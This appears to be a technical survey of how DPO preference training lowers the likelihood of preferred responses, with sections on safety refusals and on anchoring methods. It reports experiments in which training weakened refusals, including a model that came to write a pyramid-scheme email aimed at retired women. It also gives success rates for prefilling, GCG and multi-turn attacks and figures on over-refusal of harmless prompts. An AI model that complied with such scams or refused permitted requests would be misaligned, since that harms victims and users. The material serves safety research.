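Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts, and training with IPO also weakened refusals. One prompt asked for an email persuading retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama declined in both of its answers, using almost the same words, but after training it wrote the email.

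### Why preferring one refusal to another can lead to compliance

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Such a pair shows only which wording is better, not whether to refuse. If one answer begins "I cannot" and the other "I can't", and "cannot" and "can't" are treated as single tokens, training on the pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". A token that starts a compliant answer may therefore gain the most probability. The rest of the two answers is also similar, which tends to lower the preferred answer's likelihood further.

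If refusals as a group lose probability, compliant answers must gain the same amount. But the DPO loss does not require the whole group to lose probability when two refusals do. Razin and colleagues explain the shift by analogy with the one-word experiments, where they could track every token.

A follow-up test complicates this explanation. Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, preferred responses became less likely and refusal rates dropped. The result for pairs of refusals fits the analogy. But in the non-refusal pairs, the responses that lost probability were compliant, so one might expect refusals to become more likely. Other compliant answers may have gained the probability instead, or the training may have weakened the models' refusals more generally. Earlier studies had found that even SFT on harmless-looking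 data can make a model less safe.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop in refusals:

- They added an SFT loss on the preferred responses.
- They replaced the pairs with human-labelled SORRY-Bench answers from a varied set of models, always preferring a refusal to a non-refusal.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This version of the similarity score averages the hidden embeddings along each response instead of adding them up, so that longer responses don't automatically score higher.

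| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT loss |

The most informative result is in the last row, where filtering left much of the displacement in place yet improved refusals more than an SFT loss that made the preferred responses far more likely. A large fall in the likelihood of preferred refusals can therefore accompany either more refusals or fewer. The comparison was fair to the SFT loss because Razin and colleagues tried three weights for it and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

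The score mostly reflected a difference that a person would notice, as pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Filtering therefore favoured the mixed pairs, which show the model what to refuse. A developer could get much the same effect by discarding every pair whose answers have the same label, but the experiment did not test this simpler filter. Xu and colleagues had made DPO safer with a similar filter that removed pairs of two unsafe responses.

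Filtering also left only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. These fit into a single training batch of 32, so one pass over them involves much less training than one pass over the full dataset. Less training can't be the whole explanation, because refusals improved rather than staying the same. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The human-labelled pairs differed from the original ones in several ways. Other models had written the responses, people had labelled them, and every pair had one refusal and one non-refusal. Razin and colleagues also trained on these pairs with a learning rate five times lower. The pairs' success therefore doesn't show that using varied models helped.

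### How far the result generalises

The experiment shows that displacement can accompany a serious loss of safety, but its conditions were unusual. The models were small, and the training set had only a few hundred prompts, all unsafe. Razin and colleagues tested five learning rates and used the largest one that lowered the loss by the end of training. This was 50 times the rate in their main experiments on UltraFeedback. Since DPO normally needs low learning rates, a lower rate might have weakened refusals less.

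A developer who builds a safety dataset by hand can also easily avoid pairs of two refusals. This is harder when a model that is already fairly safe writes its own training pairs, as happens when developers repeat preference training over several rounds. The problem grows as the model becomes safer. If a model refuses 95% of the time on average, and its two answers to each prompt are independent samples, at least 90% of its pairs will contain two refusals.

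Razin and colleagues note that DPO and similar methods have improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests to them that displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

### The case for suppressing harmful answers

The opposing argument is that safety training should make harmful answers rare, and that the exact wording of a refusal hardly matters. In a made-up example, each opening stands for a whole answer, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I cannot" over "I can't".

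| Outcome | "I cannot" (preferred) | "I can't" (rejected) | Other refusals | Compliance | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Compliance gains | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Other refusals gain | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Other refusals gain and compliance falls | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last three rows have the same DPO loss and the same fall in the preferred refusal's likelihood, but the model complies with 62% of requests in one row and 2% in another. Duan and colleagues' results support this argument, since removing the preferred responses from DPO barely changed how harmful their model was.

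A model can also be safe without using stock refusals. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 harmful prompts. A keyword test counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked familiar refusal phrases, and GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one form of DPO, 68% of Mistral-7B-v0.3's answers lacked these phrases, but only 3% got the worst harm rating, and the average rating was 1.30. Razin and colleagues used a trained judge, so their result doesn't have the keyword test's weakness, but they measured how often the models refused, not how harmful the other answers were.

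The most direct evidence for the opposing case comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four sets of harmful prompts. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, were among the best methods at preventing harmful answers. They tracked likelihoods only in Gemma-2, where both methods made preferred responses much less likely. The main side effect was that the models refused too many harmless requests, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. The quality of their answers also fell.

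However, a low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that a model is well aligned. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01 for Llama-3.1, the DPO model's output quality collapsed, and its safety score stopped being informative because a model that writes nonsense gives no dangerous instructions.

Their own method, Suan, combines a preference loss with a penalty on each of the two responses,

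β log cosh( ½ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ),

which is zero when the response is as likely as it was under the reference model and grows when its likelihood moves in either direction. It therefore works as a likelihood anchor, though it also resists increases. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. This suggests that a large fall isn't necessary for safety. It doesn't prove that stopping the fall caused the improvement, because Suan's preference loss also differs from DPO's. In addition, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with their published defaults.

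### Where the probability went in later studies

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, came closer to measuring where the lost probability goes. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, taking the harmful answers from a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests. They measured the average log-probability of the refusals and the harmful answers over the first 100 tokens, inserting the start of a harmful answer before each refusal. DPO made refusals in this position less likely than in the original model.

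They explain that DPO almost stops updating the model once the margin is wide. With β at 0.5, as in their experiments, suppose training lowers a harmful answer's log-probability by 20 and leaves the refusal's unchanged. The margin is then 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the factor that scales DPO's update has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.00005. The model has learned to avoid one harmful answer, but further training on that pair will barely raise the refusal's likelihood.

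Zhao and colleagues propose DOOR, a loss with separate parts for the two tasks. One part is SFT on refusals, including refusals that follow the opening of a harmful answer. The other lowers the likelihood of harmful answers relative to the reference model. The SFT part keeps its full weight no matter how unlikely the harmful answer becomes. All the methods also included SFT on ordinary, harmless prompts to preserve general abilities.

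The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. In a GCG attack, an automated search finds a string of characters to add to the prompt. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works towards the harmful request over several messages. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, which the researchers used to measure unnecessary refusals.

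| Training | Prefilling attacks that succeed | GCG attacks that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |

DPO made the model safer against prefilling and GCG attacks, even though it lowered the probability of the refusals in the training data. Much of the lost probability therefore probably went to other harmless answers rather than to compliance. But SFT and DOOR, which directly raise the likelihood of refusals, protected much better against prefilling. This weaker protection is a harm of displacement, or at least of a loss that stops raising the likelihood of refusals too early. The harm is smaller than in the SORRY-Bench experiment, where training left the models less safe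 than before.

Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO mostly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, while SFT with harmful openings also changed its predictions for later tokens. A model trained with DPO may therefore learn to start with a refusal but not to return to one partway through an answer. This could explain its weakness against prefilling just as well as displacement could. The measurements cover only refusals and harmful answers from the training data, so they don't show which other responses became more likely.

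*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares Hausa models after SFT with the same models after SFT and DPO. It reports that the DPO models still refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, an improvement on SFT alone. But 94% to 95% of their refusals were rated low quality, while 32% to 45% of the SFT models' answers to harmful prompts were rated medium or high. The study attributes this to a loss that compares refusal with compliance and does not reward fluent Hausa. Displacement could produce this result by moving probability from fluent refusals to clumsy ones, which would keep users safe but serve them badly.

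*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives refusal rates for five models at each stage of training.

| Model | Harmful prompts, after SFT | Harmful prompts, after DPO | Harmless prompts, after SFT | Harmless prompts, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
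| Fanar (DPO figures estimated) | 90.0% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

In every model, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose or fell together, so DPO seems to have changed how readily the models refused in general. The two Qwen models refused fewer harmful prompts, but also fewer harmless ones. The declines are much smaller than those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and all five models still refused more harmful prompts than they had before SFT. Refusal rates alone can't show whether displacement caused the changes.

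DPO can also have too little effect. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) deals with attacks on models that use outside tools, in which a harmful request looks harmless. By the study's strictest measure, no model refused more than 25% of these attacks before DPO. After DPO on 4,410 pairs, the best model still refused only a third of them.

### How different the two answers should be

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs whose responses are clearly distinct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) starts from the same concern and treats a pair as noisy when the model represents its two responses as nearly alike. It proposes learning from these pairs by comparison, without the usual gradients, instead of applying the DPO loss to them.

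Wang and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair can also be too different from each other. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses to the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four of the models, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
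|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Best over worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 3 | 29 |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the last two rows. Training on a model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models, while preferring GPT-4o's answers gave one of the worst. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the preferred and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise superficial differences between the two sources instead of what makes an answer safe, but they couldn't identify those differences. After training on pairs that set human-preferred answers against the model's own, 51%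 of attacks succeeded. Matching the lengths of the answers lowered this only to 49%, and removing odd formatting raised it to 60%.

These results weaken the case for using responses from varied models as a remedy. They also show that on-policy pairs, the kind that weakened refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment, can work well for safety. The results may differ because the pairs were chosen differently. Taking the best and worst of several answers makes it more likely that one is safer than the other, while sampling only two from a model that usually refuses mostly yields two refusals. Wang and colleagues did not track the likelihood of preferred responses, so their safest models may have had as much displacement as the others.

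## Whether preventing the fall gives better models

The most direct test of whether the fall matters is to train the same model with and without a likelihood anchor. The anchored model should be better if the fall does harm and worse if it helps. Researchers have proposed many anchors since 2024 and usually compare them with DPO. Most report improvements, but these are generally small, and the anchors change other things besides the likelihood of preferred responses.

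### How anchors work

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that many alternatives to DPO follow the same two gradients, g⁺ and g⁻, and differ only in the weights. Call the weight of the upward push d⁺ and that of the downward push d⁻. When g⁺·g⁻ is positive, a small step keeps the preferred response from falling and the rejected one from rising if

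g⁺·g⁻ / |g⁺|² ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ |g⁻|² / (g⁺·g⁻).

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example, where the gradients have lengths of 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the preferred response becomes less likely. With a ratio above 2.5, both responses would become more likely. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike.

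The simplest anchor adds an SFT loss on the preferred response, −α log π(y⁺ | x), to the DPO loss. Pang and colleagues used it in 2024 to train models on reasoning problems, and so did the developers of Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1. It raises the ratio to

d⁺/d⁻ = 1 + α / (βσ(−m)).

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio is 21 at the start of training, far above the band in the example. As the margin m widens, DPO's pushes shrink but the SFT push doesn't, so training gradually turns into plain SFT. *Rethinking DPO* criticises the SFT term for this reason. If α is too small, the preferred response's likelihood can still fall, and if α is too large, the model moves far from the reference.

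DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards, it replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺).

DPO-Positive gives the preferred response's log-likelihood 1 + λ times the weight of the rejected response's while the preferred response is below its reference likelihood, and equal weight otherwise. Suppose the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses have fallen to −1 and −3. DPO's loss is then 0.13, but DPO-Positive's loss with λ = 5 is 3.05. The preferred response can still stay below its reference likelihood if the rejected one falls far enough. With rewards of −1 and −9, DPO-Positive's loss is only 0.05.

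*Rethinking DPO* instead limits how much the model can gain by making the rejected response less likely. Its bounded loss replaces π(y⁻ | x) with the mixture

w π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − w) π_ref(y⁻ | x).

With w = 0.5, this mixture never drops below half the rejected response's reference probability. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero therefore adds at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.07 when β = 0.1. After that, the loss can fall further only if the preferred response becomes more likely.

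The paper proves that, with a single training pair, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of its reference probability as long as the loss keeps decreasing. A similar limit holds for a whole dataset because the loss is convex in the margin. While the average loss is below its starting value, the average log-probability of preferred responses can't have dropped by more than log 2 (about 0.69), although individual responses can drop further. DPO runs often show falls of 10 or more.

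In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1, so the ratio of the preferred reward's weight to the rejected reward's is 1/f. Unlike the standard DPO loss, the modified loss rises when both implicit rewards fall by the same amount. If both drop by 10 and f is 0.95, the modified margin shrinks by 0.5. With f above 1, a shared fall lowers the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

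Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of the two gradients during training and rescales the pushes so that their ratio is |g⁻|/|g⁺|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this ratio is 2. A step that changes the two log-probabilities by −0.6C and −2.4C under DPO changes them by +0.28C and −0.57C with reward calibration.

Pipano and colleagues derive their anchor from the penalty that keeps the model near the reference. Such penalties average some function of t = π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. For the KL divergence, the function is t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, so their alternative objective for DPO can cut every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability. They prove that a penalty can avoid this problem only if its function is lowest at t = 1 or above, though this condition doesn't guarantee that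 the preferred response stays likely.

Their loss, SquaredPO, uses the function (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. It replaces each implicit reward β log t with β (log t)/t, which in effect increases β when a response loses probability. The function is not convex, although earlier work assumed that such penalties had to be.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a loss with no reference model. The first part is an SFT loss on the preferred response. The second penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, since even a bad answer contains ordinary grammar and correct steps. The third widens the gap between the two responses and switches off once the gap reaches a fixed size.

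### Results by method

The table compares each of these methods with DPO from the same study. It also includes the method from *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is for models that handle images and varies the multiplier on the rejected response during training. GSM8K tests school mathematics, IFEval tests precise instructions, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image.

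| Method | Model | Likelihood of preferred responses | Performance, DPO → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rose, but fell under DPO | GSM8K 27.5 → 26.9; IFEval 25.3 → 26.0 |
| DPO-Positive | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rose, but fell under DPO | GSM8K 27.5 → 29.0; IFEval 25.3 → 26.5 |
| Bounded loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rose, but fell under DPO | GSM8K 27.5 → 30.0; IFEval 25.3 → 27.2 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | Llama 3-8B | Higher than under DPO | MT-Bench 6.51 → 6.44 |
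| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | Qwen2-7B | Higher than under DPO | MT-Bench 6.88 → 6.88 |
| SquaredPO, one pass | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell less than under DPO | Win rate 51.8% → 50.8% |
| SquaredPO, four passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell much less than under DPO | Win rate 34.7% → 51.0% |
| SLIME | Gemma3-4B | Not reported | MT-Bench 5.15 → 6.15 |
| Reward calibration | Mistral-7B | More often held steady | Six-test average 24.3 → 36.4 |
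| Reward calibration | Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | Six-test average 44.8 → 45.3 |
| ACPO | InternVL3 (14B and 8B) | Implicit reward of +10 instead of +2 | POPE 86.9 → 89.2 (14B) and 86.9 → 89.3 (8B) |

SquaredPO's win rates are against the model before preference training. The scores come from different tests and can't be compared between studies.

### Mathematics and precise instructions

Anchors should help most on problems with few correct answers, where probability lost by a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. *Rethinking DPO* tested three anchors in the same set-up. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, a preference dataset for reasoning, after SFT on the preferred responses, and tested it on GSM8K. The bounded loss and DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO, but the SFT term scored slightly lower.

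These differences may be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 28% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the researchers trained each model only once. The bounded loss beat DPO at every mixture weight they tried, so a single lucky bounded run is a less likely explanation. But all those comparisons used the same DPO run, and if that run was unusually poor, every setting would have looked good by comparison.

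The results on IFEval varied with model size. All three anchors beat DPO in the 0.5B model after training on UltraFeedback. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bounded loss (74.3) and the SFT term (73.5) beat DPO (72.7), but DPO-Positive (72.5) did not. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so these differences are also small compared with the sampling error.

The likelihoods in the table come from another experiment, in which the researchers trained the 0.5B model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. All three anchors made the preferred responses more likely. The SFT term pushed their probability towards one and, like DPO, moved the model far from the reference, while DPO-Positive and the bounded loss kept it much closer. An anchor can therefore stop the fall without preserving the rest of the model's behaviour, which may be why the SFT term did worst on GSM8K.

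Chen and colleagues also tested mathematics, but with models trained on ordinary chat data. Reward calibration raised DPO's GSM8K score from 37.6 to 38.2 for Mistral-7B and from 34.7 to 35.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each score had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither gain is clear.

The strongest evidence for using an anchor on reasoning tasks is still Deng and colleagues' work on search agents, but they used reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that DPO on fixed pairs also needs an anchor.

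### Chat

DPO-Shift makes the cost of an anchor explicit. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with DPO, one small training step changes

preferred log-probability in proportion to (1 − f) g⁺·g⁻,

margin in proportion to (1 − f)(g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²).

The proof of the second result is for a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly. When the responses are similar, the first quantity is usually positive and the second negative, so the preferred response gains likelihood but the model separates the pair less. On UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%.

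A mild shift also does little to prevent the fall. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2, f = 0.95 reduces the preferred response's fall only from 0.6C to 0.52C. Stopping the fall would require f = 0.625, which halves the growth of the margin. Mouiche and Bahi found a similarly weak effect in Pythia-410M, where preferred responses fell by 10.6 in log-probability with DPO-Shift and by 11.9 with DPO.

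Yang and colleagues trained each of their two models with ten fixed values of f and six schedules that changed f during training. Only 10 of the 32 resulting models scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, and one tied. Models trained with the strongest anchor, f = 0.5, scored 6.12 and 6.15, well below DPO's 6.51 and 6.88. The best settings scored 6.74 for Llama 3-8B and 7.04 for Qwen2-7B, but choosing the best of 16 test scores makes a method look better than it is.

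They also measured perplexity on held-out preferred responses, which is one divided by the typical probability of a token. It was 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, so the typical token was about four times as likely under DPO-Shift. Yet at f = 0.95, neither model scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that an SFT loss could raise the likelihood of preferred responses without reliably improving a chat model. It is evidence that keeping these responses likely is not enough to make chat models better.

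Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift won more consistently in a separate test, where a judge compared its answers with DPO's. But the judge also saw the dataset's answer and was told to consider how close each model's answer was to it. This gives an advantage to a method that keeps the model near the dataset's preferred responses.

SLIME gives the best evidence that an anchor can help in chat. It beat DPO on MT-Bench in all three models tested, by 0.57 points in Llama3.2-3B, 0.63 in Qwen3-4B and 1.00 in Gemma3-4B. The SFT loss accounts for most of the gain in Gemma3-4B. When Afanasyev and Iov removed it from SLIME, the model's score dropped from 6.15 to 5.21, almost as low as DPO's 5.15. Removing the penalty on unlikely rejected tokens lowered the score only to 5.74.

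The results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, were less consistent. DPO scored higher than SLIME with Llama3.2-3B (11.1 against 9.7), and SLIME's leads with the other two models were within the reported uncertainty. SLIME's MT-Bench scores also varied with the exponent in the penalty on rejected tokens. With Gemma3-4B, five exponents from 1 to 3 gave scores between 5.66 and 6.15, with no steady trend. Afanasyev and Iov used the highest-scoring exponent, so part of the one-point gain may be luck, although every exponent beat DPO.

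Afanasyev and Iov didn't measure likelihoods, so they can't show that DPO lowered the likelihood of preferred responses or that SLIME prevented this. Extra SFT could also have helped by further training the model to follow instructions. Llama3.2-3B and Gemma3-4B began as pretrained base models and had only one earlier SFT stage, which used a third of UltraFeedback. A fully trained chat model might gain less. Qwen3-4B's starting checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, and its MT-Bench score after SFT and SLIME (5.93) was no higher than before either stage (5.95).

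Mouiche and Bahi did track likelihoods. Their gate, which weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely, made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. For Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, it turned a fall of 7.33 into a rise of 11.82. Judge models preferred the gated versions of DPO and three related methods in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. However, the comparisons covered only two models and 30 prompts. They share those prompts, so the results are far from independent, and some win rates are close to even.

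### Large gains where DPO had failed

The biggest improvements come from runs in which the method without an anchor did unusually badly. Chen and colleagues added reward calibration to seven preference losses. In Mistral-7B, it raised the average score by 12.2 points for DPO and 19.8 points for another loss, DDRO. Changes for the other five ranged from −0.05 to +0.39 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest change among the seven was 1.33 points, and DPO gained 0.48.

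The two weak Mistral runs had identical scores on three of the tests, including 11.66% on MMLU-Pro and 22.70% on ARC. Guessing would give about 10% and 25%, because MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options and ARC questions usually have four, so both models had probably stopped answering the multiple-choice questions sensibly. After calibration, all seven losses had averages between 36.2 and 36.4. Calibration fixed the two failed runs but didn't produce a model clearly better than the others.

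Loss of general ability doesn't fully explain the weak DPO run either. That model scored 37.6% on GSM8K, almost as high as after calibration, even though its multiple-choice scores had collapsed. A problem with answer format could produce this pattern. The DDRO model failed more generally, scoring zero on GSM8K.

In Pythia-2.8B, calibration helped DPO more modestly, raising its average from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on how heavily the method smoothed its estimates over training steps. The calibrated model also won 70.6% of chat comparisons with the baseline. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a loss that already kept the preferred response likely, the calibrated model won only 51.4%. These results support their conclusion that calibration helps mainly when the original run lowers the likelihood of both responses or is otherwise unstable.

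SquaredPO likewise helped most when DPO trained for too long. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass, the two losses were also almost level on MT-Bench (7.93 for DPO and 7.92 for SquaredPO) and AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% and 29.2%). DPO got much worse with more training and SquaredPO didn't, but the highest win rate in the table is still DPO's after one pass. SquaredPO made it less important to stop training at the right time, but it didn't produce a better model than DPO stopped early.

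Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability during the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Longer DPO training therefore tends to deepen an existing fall, and quality dropped over the same period. This is consistent with a large fall doing harm, but the model was also moving further from the reference model in other ways.

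### Images and text

A model that describes images can produce a fluent answer from common word patterns without using the picture. Huang and colleagues argue that displacement makes this problem worse. A correct description and a wrong one often name many of the same objects, so lowering the likelihood of the wrong one also makes the model less confident about objects it has identified correctly.

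Their method, ACPO, applies DPO's full downward push until the margin reaches a target that grows with the combined length of the two responses. It then multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by

a = (r⁺ − target) / r⁻,

which keeps the modified margin r⁺ − a r⁻ at the target. If the target is 20 and the implicit rewards are +10 and −20, a is 0.5. In practice, Huang and colleagues keep a between 0.3 and 0.95.

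They trained the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 on about 320,000 private preference pairs. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses while seeing the full image. The model being trained wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without seeing the image or by continuing the start of the preferred response.

DPO lowered the 14B model's POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. The 8B model's score fell from 88.8 to 86.9 with DPO and rose to 89.3 with ACPO. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about images, the 14B model scored 0.48 before training, 0.50 after DPO and 0.57 after ACPO. Huang and colleagues found that ACPO's advantage over DPO on the main hallucination tests was statistically significant. ACPO's gains are thus more consistent than those of most text anchors, although most of its advantage over DPO on POPE comes from avoiding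 the drop that DPO caused.

DPO's low POPE scores can't come from preferred responses becoming less likely overall than they were before training, because in this run they ended up more likely on average. Their average implicit reward under DPO rose early in training and then declined, but it ended at about +2, above its starting value of zero. With β = 0.1, that is a gain of about 20 in log-probability. A few important tokens, such as the names of objects, may still have lost probability without lowering the average.

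ACPO ended with an implicit reward of about +10 and a margin of 30, compared with DPO's margin of about 27. The experiment mainly shows that raising the likelihood of good responses further can help. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues similarly argue that developers should raise the likelihood of responses better than the model's own. GPT-4o's descriptions were probably better than the model's own, especially when the alternative came from a model that couldn't see the image.

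In the same study, the effect of a method also depended on the model. DPO-Shift raised the 14B model's POPE score to 89.0 but left the 8B model at 86.9, the same as DPO. Huang and colleagues also removed parts of ACPO one at a time. When they stopped reducing the push on rejected responses, the loss became ordinary DPO and the POPE score dropped to 86.9. When they removed the length-based target, the POPE score was 88.5, and the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, dropped from 0.830 to 0.808. Part of ACPO's overall advantage therefore comes from how it treats length.

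### What else an anchor changes

An anchor can improve a model by keeping it closer to the reference, even if the likelihood of the preferred responses doesn't matter in itself. SquaredPO may well work this way. Suppose training lowers only the log-probability of the rejected response, with β = 0.01, the value Pipano and colleagues used. To reach a margin of 2, DPO has to lower that log-probability by 200, and SquaredPO by less than 4. SquaredPO's loss can therefore flatten out after a much smaller change to the model, and DPO with a larger β or fewer steps might show the same resistance to long training. The comparison could also understate how well SquaredPO can do, because Pipano and colleagues used a β chosen for DPO and didn't tune it for SquaredPO.

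Anchors also change the size of the updates. If the preferred response has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected response has −3, DPO scales its update by σ(−2), or 0.12. An anchor that multiplies the rejected reward by 0.5 reduces the margin from 2 to 0.5 and raises the factor to σ(−0.5), or 0.38. The upward push on the preferred response is then 3.2 times as strong as in DPO. The downward push on the rejected response is 1.6 times as strong, even though the anchor was supposed to weaken it. Mouiche and Bahi point out that their gate has this effect, and DPO-Shift and ACPO have it too.

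Reward calibration can slow learning instead. In the example above, the margin grew by 0.85C per step, compared with 1.8C under DPO. The AdamW optimiser, which several of these studies used, partly corrects for the overall size of the gradient, so the difference may be smaller in real runs. AdamW doesn't correct for changes in which pairs contribute most to each update.

Answer length is another problem, because judge models often favour longer answers. Yang and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO tended to write longer and less meaningful answers than those trained with DPO-Shift, which could have raised DPO's scores on MT-Bench and hidden a benefit of the anchor. Huang and colleagues checked that answers had similar lengths in their judged comparison. But their judge treated the preferred responses as the standard, much as Yang and colleagues' judge did, so their test also favours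 methods that imitate those responses.

The choice of baselines matters most for the newer designs. Anyone proposing a complicated anchor should compare it with the simple SFT term, but few do:

- Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift only with DPO, partly because of the cost of running more methods.
- Pipano and colleagues compared SquaredPO with DPO and one other loss, χPO, which has a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model.
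- Afanasyev and Iov compared SLIME with DPO and SimPO, neither of which has an SFT term.
- Huang and colleagues tested five alternatives to ACPO, but not the SFT term or DPO-Positive.

Chen and colleagues included CPO, which adds an SFT term to a version of DPO without a reference model. CPO without calibration scored 35.9 with Mistral-7B and 45.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, while DPO with calibration scored 36.4 and 45.3. Adding calibration to DPO therefore had little or no advantage over using CPO's simpler SFT term, even where calibration improved DPO's score by 12 points.

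### A comparison that would isolate the fall

A better experiment would control the final likelihood of preferred responses directly. Researchers could start several runs from the same SFT model and the same pairs, and add a penalty to the DPO loss such as

γ ( average of log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − c )².

The number c is the target change in the preferred responses' log-probability by the end of the run, and γ sets how strictly training enforces it. Values of c such as −40, −20, 0 and +20 would produce models in which this log-probability had fallen by different amounts, stayed level or risen. Existing anchors only raise the likelihood relative to DPO, but this penalty could also make it fall further than DPO does.

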